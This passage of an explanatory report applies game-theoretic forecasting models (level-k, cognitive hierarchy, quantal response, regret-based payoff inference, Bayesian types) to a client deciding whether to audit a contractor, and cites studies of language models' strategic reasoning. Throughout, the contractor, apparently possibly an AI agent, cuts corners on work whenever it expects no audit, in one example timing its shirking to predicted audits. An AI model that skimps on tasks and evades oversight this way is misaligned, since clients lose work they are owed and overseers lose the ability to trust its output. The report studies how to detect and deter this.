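In this model, unlike in Nash equilibrium, the contractor's own incentives affect its behaviour. Raising g from 5 to 8 increases the forecast from 0.49 to 0.61 at precision 1, and from 0.38 to 0.43 at precision 4. But the model still assumes that each side knows the other's choice probabilities.

### Level-k

Level-k drops the equilibrium condition. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Wright and Leyton-Brown contrast this finite series of best responses with the equilibrium models, which all look for a fixed point. The forecaster has to estimate the counterpart's level and specify what level 0 does. With g = 5 and a random level 0, the audit game gives:

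| Level | Client | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | random |
| 1 | audits | cuts corners |
| 2 | audits | complies |
| 3 | trusts | complies |
| 4 | trusts | cuts corners |
| 5 | audits | cuts corners |

A level-1 contractor expects audits half the time, so it cuts corners. A level-2 contractor complies because it expects a level-1 client, which audits. From level 5, the pattern repeats every four levels.

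Misjudging the contractor's level by one can therefore reverse the forecast. If the client mistakes a level-1 contractor for a level-2 one, it forecasts compliance with certainty, trusts the contractor and gets 0 instead of 2. Changing the rule for level 0 can also reverse the forecast. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown stress that a forecaster must choose a level-0 rule before using any model of this kind. A plausible rule for a language model is that it follows its instructions, so here a level-0 contractor would comply and a level-0 client would trust. Under that rule, a level-2 contractor cuts corners and a level-4 contractor complies, both the opposite of what the table shows.

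Modellers usually make these predictions less extreme by mixing several levels and giving each an error rate. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced in 1994, uses logit responses at every level above 0. If both sides have precision 4, a level-1 contractor cuts corners with probability 0.88 and a level-2 contractor with probability 0.004. At precision 1 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.47, so misjudging the level changes the prediction much less.

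### Cognitive hierarchy

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004. In it, a player best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own. In their one-parameter version, the levels follow a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = exp(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where f(k) is the share of players at level k and τ is the mean level. The forecaster estimates τ and again has to specify level 0. This model has no equilibrium condition, because players ignore anyone at their own level or above, but it does assume that they know the relative shares of the levels below them.

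With τ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 contractor therefore thinks that 40% of clients choose at random and 60% always audit. It expects an audit with probability 0.8 and complies, as do all higher levels. Only level 1 and half of level 0 cut corners, so the forecast probability of cutting corners is 0.45, compared with 0.59 when τ = 0.73. The client would switch to trusting if the forecast fell below 1/3, which happens once τ is slightly above 2.

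| Model | Parameters to estimate | Equilibrium condition | Forecast of corner-cutting, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | yes | 0.33 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | precision | yes | 0.49 at precision 1, 0.38 at precision 4 |
| Logit response to a given belief | precision, belief about audits | no | 0.62 at precision 1, 0.88 at precision 4, if it expects audits half the time |
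| Level-k | level, level-0 rule | no | 1 at levels 1, 4 and 5; 0 at levels 2 and 3 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | mean level, level-0 rule | no | 0.59 if the mean is 0.73, 0.45 if it is 1.5 |

All five also need the payoffs.

### How well the models predict people

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models on ten published datasets containing 13,863 choices by people in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model's parameters on nine-tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each game had been held out once. They scored each model by the probability it had given to the choices people made.

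Nash equilibrium could not compete in its pure form because, in 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that somebody took. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a probability that players choose at random. The fitted probability was well over half, and the adjusted equilibrium still did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten datasets. It did unusually well on one dataset whose subjects were fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students.

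The combined data were about 10^90 times as likely under the Poisson cognitive hierarchy as under random guessing, and about 10^109 times as likely under quantal level-k. The ratio was about 10^110 for the model Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend, which has two parameters and combines Poisson levels with logit responses. These ratios are so large partly because they multiply across more than a thousand choices. Quantal response equilibrium did better than the purely level-based models on some datasets and worse on others, which suggests that people both make errors that reduce their payoffs only slightly and reason only a few steps ahead.

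Most people were near the bottom of the hierarchy. The quantal level-k model put 32% of them at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested a mean level of 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown put it between 0.70 and 0.76 with more than 99% probability. (The paper's introduction prints a lower range, 0.51 to 0.59.)

### How deeply language models reason

In a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2 and level-3 players guess 14.8. The human subjects in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment averaged 36.7. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models of the time guessed around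 18, compared with 37 for humans.

A guess of 18 is between levels 2 and 3, so these models reasoned further than most people but did not play the equilibrium. Their guess would also have been too low to do best against people. If the others average 36.7, the ideal guess is about 24.5, and 18 would be ideal only if they averaged 27.

Teo concluded from his own experiments that language models have fixed levels. These experiments are much weaker evidence, because they come from one independent researcher's working draft and use only Qwen 2.5, an old family of open models. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, and a higher temperature only widened the clusters. The three-billion-parameter model also guessed very differently depending on a technical setting, about 0.9 when its weights were compressed to four bits and about 44.5 at eight bits. An observer who didn't know about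 the compression would have placed the same model near equilibrium in one case and below level 1 in the other.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted both kinds of hierarchy to six older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using four classic games and 11 randomly generated ones. The models' mean levels were close to the human figure, between 0.66 and 1.13 under level-k and between 0.44 and 1.25 under the Poisson version. But scaffolding changed these levels a lot. GPT-4o mini's Poisson level fell from 0.61 to 0.05 when the model could consult a second copy of itself before choosing, and rose to 1.15 when the prompt included a record of earlier rounds.

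Classic games are poor for measuring a player's level. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, every level above 0 takes the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents games in which each level up to 9 or 10 takes a different action. In one of them, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. A player gets 24 extra points for asking for exactly two less than the other, or 8 for asking for one less. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The audit game does not separate all the levels in this way, since levels 1, 4 and 5 all cut corners.

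The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the percentage of answers at exactly the right level. For the second condition, it includes only opponents that rarely made errors.

| Game | Level described: Sonnet 4.6 | Level described: other three | Past moves only: all four |
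|---|---|---|---|
| Modified request game | 49.0 | 88.5 to 91.0 | 80.5 to 90.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 | 87.5 to 92.5 | 10.0 to 18.0 |
| Nash demand game | 49.0 | 83.5 to 88.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Five-player ring game | 41.1 | 71.1 to 86.7 | 55.0 to 65.6 |

Sonnet 4.6 calculated each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps, usually stopping one short beyond level 4. When the opponent's level was known, 91% to 100% of its answers were within one level of the target. In the audit game, an error of one level would reverse the forecast at every second level.

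When the models had to infer an opponent's level from past moves, they often made the opposite mistake against the simplest opponents. They should have best-responded just once to a level-0 opponent, but they reasoned several steps further, even though they had correctly identified the opponent in their written reasoning. The beauty-contest guesses likewise reflected too many steps of reasoning for a human crowd.

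Zhang and Sarkar measured what models can do when told to respond to a particular opponent, so their results don't establish how deeply a model reasons when the prompt doesn't describe the opponent. But the same model played level 3 or level 9 depending on what it knew about its opponent, which makes it hard to treat the level as a fixed property of a model. The contractor's level therefore depends largely on what the contractor believes about the client.

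### How close language models come to equilibrium

Small models can be very bad at finding equilibria in unfamiliar games. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B randomly generated payoff tables with no names or stories and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. An answer passed if the players' combined gain from switching to best responses was less than a fifth of the payoff range, and the best of four attempts counted.

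The model passed in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Giving every action equal probability would have passed in 18%, 4% and 4%, and choosing the action with the best worst case would have passed in 72%, 74% and 28%. Yet the model had perfect accuracy on textbook games, which it could recognise. It may therefore matter whether the audit game is presented to a contractor as a labelled inspection game or embedded in a work order without that label.

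This experiment is weak evidence about stronger agents. It mostly used one nine-billion-parameter model, which had to answer in a strict data format without writing out its reasoning. Training on solved games with two and three actions raised the pass rate on five-action games from 2% to 61%, or to 33% if only the first attempt counted.

Frontier models do much better. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran 40,412 matches between twelve models in 50 betting games with hidden cards, which were newly generated so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. In the 27 games for which they computed exact equilibria, frontier models earned the equilibrium value, while weaker models lost to equilibrium play. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated strength, although its lead over GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, was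 about three chips per game behind. Judged by their earnings, the most capable models therefore play close to equilibrium in zero-sum games with clear rules.

However, an agent can earn the equilibrium value without choosing actions with the equilibrium probabilities. Against a client that audits with probability 0.6, a contractor with g = 5 earns 2 points per job whether it always cuts corners, never does, or does so a third of the time. Its earnings would match the equilibrium value in all three cases, but a forecast that it cuts corners with probability 1/3 would be badly wrong in the first two.

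*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines choice probabilities in asymmetric matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match, the other wants them to differ, and the prizes are unequal. As in the audit game, a player's own prize does not affect its choices in Nash equilibrium. But all six models, including Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku, responded to their own prize when they reasoned before answering, with estimated slopes of 0.33 to 0.36 instead of the zero that Nash equilibrium predicts. Logit response and quantal response equilibrium both predict a response in this direction, so the result counts against Nash equilibrium but does not show which of these two alternatives is more accurate.

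The models differed more in the other role. At one payoff setting, Gemini never chose the action labelled Left, while Qwen3.8 chose it in 2% of replies and Haiku in 19%. A parameter fitted to one model in one role may not transfer to another model or role.

People still beat language models in some games, including a tournament of Colonel Blotto reported in *Not Yet* (2026). Players in Colonel Blotto divide a limited force among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. The game has many possible allocations and usually only mixed equilibria, so success depends on anticipating how a whole field of opponents will divide their forces. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) studied older models in mostly repeated games and found that they used some of the same rules of thumb as people but applied them more rigidly.

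### Choosing a rule with little data

The forecaster should first calculate each model's forecast, because the choice between models may not affect the decision. If g is 1.5, every level above 0 complies. Logit response puts the probability of corner-cutting at 0.22 at precision 1 if the contractor expects audits half the time, and lower at higher precision. The client can therefore trust the contractor without deciding how rational it is.

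When the behavioral models disagree, logit response with a range of beliefs is a reasonable default for an unfamiliar AI agent. It never rules out an action, and it doesn't require the forecaster to choose a level of reasoning. Its predictions also change with the agent's own incentives, as the language models' choices did in *Do Language Models Mix?*. The human range for precision, converted to the game's payoff units, is a starting point, although a capable model in a clearly described game may well be more precise.

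Estimating the range of beliefs deserves more effort than estimating the precision. If g = 5 and the contractor's estimate of the audit probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the forecast is 0.58 at precision 0.8 and 0.60 at precision 3.2, so precision hardly matters. If the client knows that the estimate is between 0.5 and 1, the forecasts become 0.36 and 0.22, and the client should audit at the lower precision and trust at the higher. A better estimate of precision is worth the effort only in a close case like this.

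Equilibrium deserves substantial weight when the counterpart is a frontier model, the two sides' interests are directly opposed and both can see the payoffs, as in the betting games. It deserves less when the counterpart's goals are private or the forecast has to be an exact probability. A single level of reasoning deserves much weight only if the forecaster knows what the counterpart has been told about her. For example, a contractor told in its prompt that the client audits all suspicious work will probably behave like level 2, however deeply it could reason in a test.

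Without such knowledge, the client can calculate how sure it must be of the contractor's level before changing its decision. Suppose the contractor with g = 5 either complies, as levels 2 and 3 do, or makes a logit response with precision 1 while expecting audits half the time. The client should trust the contractor only if the first case has a probability above 0.46, or above 0.62 if the precision is 4.

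## Inferring the counterpart's objectives from its past choices

So far the client has either known g or guessed a range for it. A client that has dealt with the same contractor before can replace some of that guesswork with evidence from the contractor's past choices. If the contractor has kept cutting corners despite frequent audits, it presumably gains a lot when it escapes one.

Economists usually infer players' objectives from their choices by assuming equilibrium. If each player best-responds to the others, an analyst can work backwards from the observed behaviour to payoffs that would make that behaviour a best response. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) looks for payoffs that make the observed actions consistent with an equilibrium, and *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) accepts approximate equilibria. A weaker assumption is that the counterpart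 learns from experience well enough to avoid large and lasting losses.

### Regret and no-regret learning

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the single best fixed action throughout, if the other side had acted exactly as it did. Let d_t and a_t be the client's and the contractor's actions in round t, and let U(d, a) be the contractor's payoff. Its average regret over T rounds is

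R = max over a of (1/T) × Σ_t [U(d_t, a) − U(d_t, a_t)]

No-regret learning is any way of choosing actions that brings R down to zero or below as the rounds accumulate. Many simple algorithms do this, including Hedge, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. A player in a stable Nash equilibrium has no regret, but a player can also have low regret while its behaviour keeps changing and its beliefs about the other side are wrong. When all the players learn this way, their play can settle into a wider range of outcomes than the Nash equilibria.

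Regret can be negative. For example, a contractor that could tell when an audit was coming and cut corners only on the other jobs would earn more than it could by always or never cutting corners.

### Which payoffs fit the record

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used low regret to infer how much advertisers value a click in search-engine auctions. For each fixed bid b that an advertiser could have made throughout, let ΔP(b) be the change in its average probability of getting a click and ΔC(b) the change in its average cost. A value per click v is consistent with average regret of at most ε if, for every b,

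v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε

Bids that would have won more clicks put an upper limit of (ΔC(b) + ε)/ΔP(b) on v, and bids that would have won fewer put a lower limit on it. The consistent values therefore form an interval from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. Bids come in whole pennies, so a computer can check every one. If the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit, no value fits at that ε, and the analyst has to allow more regret.

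In the audit game, g takes the place of v. Suppose the client has a record of 100 jobs:

| | Contractor complied | Contractor cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Client trusted | 20 | 40 |
| Client audited | 10 | 30 |

The contractor earned 2 on each of the 30 jobs where it complied and g on each of the 40 where it cut corners without an audit, an average of 0.6 + 0.4g. Always cutting corners would have earned it 0.6g, and always complying would have earned it 2. So its regret is the larger of

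- 0.2g − 0.6, for not always cutting corners
- 1.4 − 0.4g, for not always complying

If average regret is at most 0.1, g is between 3.25 and 3.5. Allowing regret of up to 0.2 widens the range to between 3 and 4. The two expressions are equal at g = 3.33, where regret reaches its minimum of about 0.07. Nekipelov and colleagues choose their point estimate in a similar way, but they minimise regret as a share of what the best fixed action would have earned. That method also gives 3.33 here.

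The minimum is above zero because the contractor's timing was slightly worse than chance. It cut corners on 75% of the jobs the client audited and on 67% of the others.

In this game, the point estimate depends only on the audit rate. It is the value of g at which always cutting corners and always complying would have given the contractor the same payoff, so it would still be 3.33 if the contractor had cut corners half as often. An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium would get the same number, since equilibrium also requires the contractor to be indifferent between the two. The weaker assumption therefore adds an interval around the equilibrium estimate without changing the estimate itself. If the contractor had cut corners on every job, the analyst could infer only that g is at least 3.33.

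### From payoffs to a forecast

A contractor with g = 3.33 is indifferent when the client audits 40% of jobs, so its payoffs don't predict what it will do at that rate. The client's best forecast there is the past frequency, 70%. The estimate of g is useful when the client considers changing the rate. If the client audits 50% of jobs, a contractor with g between 3.25 and 3.5 can expect at most 1.75 from cutting corners and 2 from complying, so the forecast is compliance. The client earned 1.7 per job over the 100 jobs. It would earn 3.5 per job if it audited half of them and the contractor always complied.

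For a smaller change, the best action may depend on where g lies in the interval. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, predict the action that is best for the largest share of the values in the interval. If the client announced an audit rate of 42%, complying would be best for any g below 3.45. That covers 79% of the interval from 3.25 to 3.5, so the rule predicts compliance.

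Alaei and colleagues study an agent that sees the current cost of each of its k actions before choosing. They prove that if the agent's total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the predicted actions have total regret of order k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T. The guarantee is purely theoretical and covers how good the predicted actions are for the agent, but not whether the agent will take them, because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good actions.

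Another approach, quantal regret, keeps every candidate value but gives less weight to those that imply more regret. The weight on each g is proportional to exp(−λ × R(g)), where R(g) is the contractor's regret if its payoff is g. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) set λ to 3 in games with payoffs of up to 22. The payoffs in the audit game are about a quarter of that size, so a comparable λ is about 12. If g could be anything from 2 to 8, this λ gives an average g of 3.5 and puts 87% of the weight on values below 4. For those values, a 50% audit rate is enough to make complying the better action. With λ at 3, the average would be 4.1 and only 54% of the weight would be on values below 4. The client should probably treat compliance as likely rather than certain.

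### Tests with known payoffs

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. In a typical account, they could explain the bids on about 30% of listings as having almost no regret. Regret on the other listings was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers seemed to bid about 60% of their value per click, but nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so the researchers could not check their estimates.

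In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the values inferred from people's bids against the true values, because they had assigned the true values. In each of 24 laboratory sessions, five people competed in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. Each person had a different value per click, from 21 to 45 coins. Half of the sessions used a payment rule called VCG, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The other half used GSP, in which a winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position, and the best bid depends on what the others do.

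The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as practice and estimated values from the second half. In the VCG auctions, the minimum-regret estimates had a typical error of 23.37%, almost the same as the 23.38% from averaging a player's bids. In the GSP auctions, the error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for a method that assumes each player best-responds to the distribution of other bids, and 30.6% for one that assumes a particular equilibrium. Only the improvement over the equilibrium method was statistically significant.

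The low-regret assumption held better for some players than for others. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Low-value players kept bidding for top positions that weren't worth the price to them, as if their value were higher. In the GSP auctions, the minimum-regret estimates for the lowest-value players averaged 137% of their true value. A contractor that cuts corners more often than its own interests justify could mislead the client in the same way.

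Noti's test is the closest to the audit game. It uses data from an earlier experiment with 12 games in which two players have two actions each and the only equilibrium is mixed. In each of 108 sessions, eight people played for 200 rounds. Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from the players' choices, and compared the estimate with the true payoff, which was between 0 and 22.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
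|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

In the two sampling models, players best-respond to a small sample, either of the opponent's past actions or of their own past payoffs. In impulse balance, they react to the payoffs they just missed. All four behavioural models beat Nash equilibrium. Their estimates were close to the true values more often than those from quantal regret, but they also had more large errors. Since minimum regret and Nash equilibrium give roughly the same estimate in games like these, the poor result for Nash is also evidence against the figure of 3.33.

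### Predicting bids

An estimate of the counterpart's payoffs shows which way its behaviour should move after a change, but not how fast. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, therefore estimated a learning rule as well. They used two weeks of hourly bids by several thousand Bing advertisers, inferred each advertiser's value per click by quantal regret, and then fitted several rules for updating bids. In the most successful one, gradient learning,

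next bid = current bid + η × (slope of the advertiser's profit at the current bid)

where η controls how quickly the advertiser reacts. They compared this with best response, in which the advertiser makes whatever bid would have been best in the previous hour, and with machine-learning models that saw only past bids. An ordinary test used the last 10% of each advertiser's bids. A harder one trained the methods on bids made at night and tested them on daytime bids, using 762 days on which the daytime bids were clearly higher. The table gives the average percentage error, leaving out outliers, when the methods had to predict a whole series of bids without seeing any of them.

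| Method | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Best response | 27.4 | 19.7 |
| Random forest | 10.4 | 20.3 |
| Linear model | 10.7 | 22.1 |
| Prophet (forecasting software from Facebook) | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Neural network | 11.7 | 22.6 |

When conditions stayed the same, an advertiser's past bids best predicted its later ones, and modeling its objectives did not improve the forecast. When bids shifted, gradient learning was the most accurate, but it had an advantage because it still received hourly data on clicks and prices during the test, while the machine-learning models received no new information. Given the same economic data, the neural network did almost as well. The test with shifted bids therefore mostly shows the value of knowing the counterpart's current conditions. Noti and Syrgkanis did not test a change in the auction's rules, which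 is closer to what the client is planning.

Noti and Syrgkanis also reduced the median error on the ordinary test from 9.3% to 7.8% by assuming that advertisers cared about their ads' visibility as well as profit, rather than profit alone. A client could be making a similar mistake if it assumes that the contractor cares only about the payoffs in the table.

### Payoffs fitted to language models

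The auction studies observed people and firms. Researchers have since fitted payoff functions to language models, though with much less checking. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents act as two firms choosing how much to produce. A firm that produces x earns x × (15 − total output). In equilibrium each produces 5, but they earn most together if each produces 3.75. Yao and colleagues assumed that an agent maximises its own profit plus θ times the other firm's, minus a penalty, weighted by γ, for producing a different amount. If γ is zero, the agent's output x and the other firm's output y imply

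θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y

Both agents began at 5, which implies a θ of 0. One then cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, giving a θ of 0.4. By the fifth round both produced 3.75 and θ was 1. θ fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and to 0 in the last round, when no future cooperation was left to protect.

If a weight goes from 0 to 1 and back within one game, the agent's objective is not fixed, and a forecaster also needs to know how the weight changes. Yao and colleagues propose rules for this, based on the number of rounds left and on whether the other side has stopped cooperating. They derived the rules from the agents' written reasoning and from the same experiments the rules are meant to explain, and did not test them on new games. Each round also provides only one equation for two unknown weights, so when an agent responded to an uncooperative opponent, Yao and colleagues assumed θ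 was 0 and solved for γ.

This game also shows how the low-regret method can fail. If an analyst didn't know the number 15 and saw only the rounds in which both firms produced 3.75, the method would estimate 11.25 with zero regret, because a selfish firm facing that number would produce exactly 3.75 when its rival did the same. The method holds the other side's actions fixed, so it cannot account for an agent that gives up profit now to keep the other side cooperating. In the last round, an agent produced 5.25, which is the selfish choice against an output of 4.5 if the number is 15 but not if it is 11.25. A contractor that complies to reduce future audits would similarly appear to gain less from cutting corners than it actually does.

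*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) fits a five-parameter payoff function to language models' choices among eight actions in a dispute over Greenland, assuming logit response. A model that often chooses coercion may get a higher estimated weight on its own material or strategic gains. But it could also choose coercion because it misread the scenario, and the fitted weight would not distinguish the two explanations.

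### Goals and defects of rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for inferring goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores what an agent does, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas the inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour. In 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

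Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which choice is best. If the agent chooses optimally, observing it in more environments narrows down the rest. A contractor that always cuts corners at a 40% audit rate could have any g above 3.33, but if it switches to complying when the audit rate passes 60%, its g must be 5.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

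One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help. Three of the simplest explanations for any behaviour are

- an agent that wants nothing and is built to behave that way
- an agent whose only reward is for doing exactly what it does, and which takes the best immediate action
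- an agent with the opposite reward, which always takes the worst action

Any explanation of an agent's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the simplest explanations contain little else. A realistic account of the agent's goals and biases takes longer to describe. The argument is partly informal because a program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the conclusion is false in some contrived languages.

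Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with an AI system that tries to learn what people want and then acts on it, so confusing a goal with its opposite would be disastrous. A forecaster has an easier task, because it only needs to predict behavior. A contractor that has reversed payoffs and always picks the worst action will respond to a new audit rate exactly as an ordinary contractor does, so the client doesn't need to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows how the agent behaves in every situation, which would leave nothing to forecast. The client, however, has seen the contractor at only one audit rate. The ambiguity matters to the client when two explanations fit the contractor's past choices but predict different future ones.

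### Competing accounts of the audit record

The client's record has at least two such explanations. In one, the contractor is a low-regret learner with g = 3.33 and will comply if audits rise to 50%. In the other, it delivers poor work on 70% of jobs because its control code hits a time limit. Such a contractor will continue to cut corners at the same rate whatever the client does. Logit response gives forecasts in between. If a contractor with precision λ cuts corners 70% of the time when the client audits 40% of jobs, then

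g = (2 + ln(7/3)/λ)/0.6

| Account | g | Cuts corners at 50% audits | Cuts corners at 80% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret learner | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit response, precision 4 | 3.69 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Logit response, precision 1 | 4.75 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Time limit | any | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The client can use regret to choose between these accounts only if it already assumes that regret is low. If g were 4.75, the contractor's average regret over the 100 jobs would be 0.35. The client could not detect this from the record, which also fits g = 3.33 with an average regret of 0.07.

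The choice of explanation affects what the client should do. Suppose the client is considering auditing either half of all jobs or every job. If the contractor is a low-regret learner that complies under both policies, the client earns 3.5 per job from auditing half and 3 from auditing all. If the time limit is the cause, the client earns 1.75 per job from auditing half and 2.3 from auditing all. Auditing half is better only if the client assigns the learner explanation a probability above 0.52.

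Outside knowledge can narrow the accounts down. The contract may show roughly what the contractor saves by cutting corners, which limits g and, through the formula above, the precision. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research on learning the planner separately from examples. A client with access to the same model and scaffolding as an AI contractor could do something similar. It could give the agent tasks with known payoffs, measure how closely the agent's choices follow them, and use the result to interpret the agent's choices when its payoffs are hidden. This assumes that the agent is about as rational on real jobs as on the test tasks.

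Experiments on real jobs help most when the accounts make very different predictions. Extending the time limit while keeping audits at 40% would reduce corner-cutting if the time limit is the cause, and should make little difference otherwise. If the audit rate is instead raised to 80%, the time-limit account predicts about 14 cases of corner-cutting in 20 jobs, logit response with precision 1 predicts about five, and the other two accounts predict almost none. The client should announce the new rate, because a contractor that has to learn it from experience may keep cutting corners for a while, and the client could mistake this slow learning for an effect of the time limit.

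Experimenting with audits costs the client nothing on average. At an 80% audit rate, the client would earn about 2.1 per job if the contractor still cut corners 70% of the time, and 3.2 if the contractor always complied, compared with 1.7 before.

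## Matching the counterpart to a set of known behaviour types

The low-regret learner and the agent with a time limit are both examples of what researchers call a type, a complete hypothesis about how the counterpart (here, the contractor) picks actions based on the history of play. A client can write down several types before the first job, give each one a probability, and revise the probabilities after every job.

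Types come from Harsanyi's work on games with private information, and AI researchers later adopted them for agents that meet strangers. Albrecht and Stone (2017) survey this approach alongside other ways of modelling agents in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. They note that learning a model from scratch can take many observations, but a forecaster whose list already includes the right type, or a close one, can often recognise it after a few. An expert can write the types, or a program can extract them from records of other agents or generate them from a description of the task. The behavioural rules already applied to the contractor, such as logit response with g = 5, can also serve as types.

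### Updating after each job

Suppose the client considers three possible types of contractor. The first two columns of numbers give the probability that each type cuts corners, depending on what the client did on the previous job.

| Type | After an unaudited job | After an audited job | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Erratic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Reactive | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

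Let P(θ) be the prior probability of type θ, and let π_θ(a | H) be the probability that this type takes action a after history H. If the contractor has taken actions a_1 to a_t, then

- L(θ) = π_θ(a_1 | H_0) × π_θ(a_2 | H_1) × … × π_θ(a_t | H_{t−1})
- Pr(θ | H_t) = P(θ) × L(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) × L(θ′)
- forecast of action a = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H_t) × π_θ(a | H_t)

Here H_t is the history after t jobs, and L(θ) is the probability of everything the contractor has done so far under type θ. A type therefore gains weight when it predicts the contractor's choices better than the other types do. The last line is the forecast, a weighted average of the types' predictions.

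Now suppose the contractor cuts corners after an unaudited job, complies after an audit, and cuts corners again after another unaudited job.

| Job | Client on the previous job | Contractor | Careful | Erratic | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | trusted | cut corners | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 2 | audited | complied | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 3 | trusted | cut corners | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

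After three jobs, the reactive type is the clear favourite. If the client trusted the contractor on the third job, the forecast for the fourth is 0.81 and the client should audit; if the client audited, the forecast is 0.18 and it should trust. With equal priors the first figure would be 0.84, so the choice of prior matters little here. However, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found in a large set of simulations that priors can affect long-run payoffs, by an amount that depends on how far ahead the forecaster plans.

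The calculation assumes that the client eventually learns whether unaudited jobs were done well, for instance because faults appear in use. If faults appeared in only 60% of badly done jobs, the apparently clean second job would be weaker evidence. The probability of the reactive type would then be 0.74, and the forecast after trusting would be 0.79.

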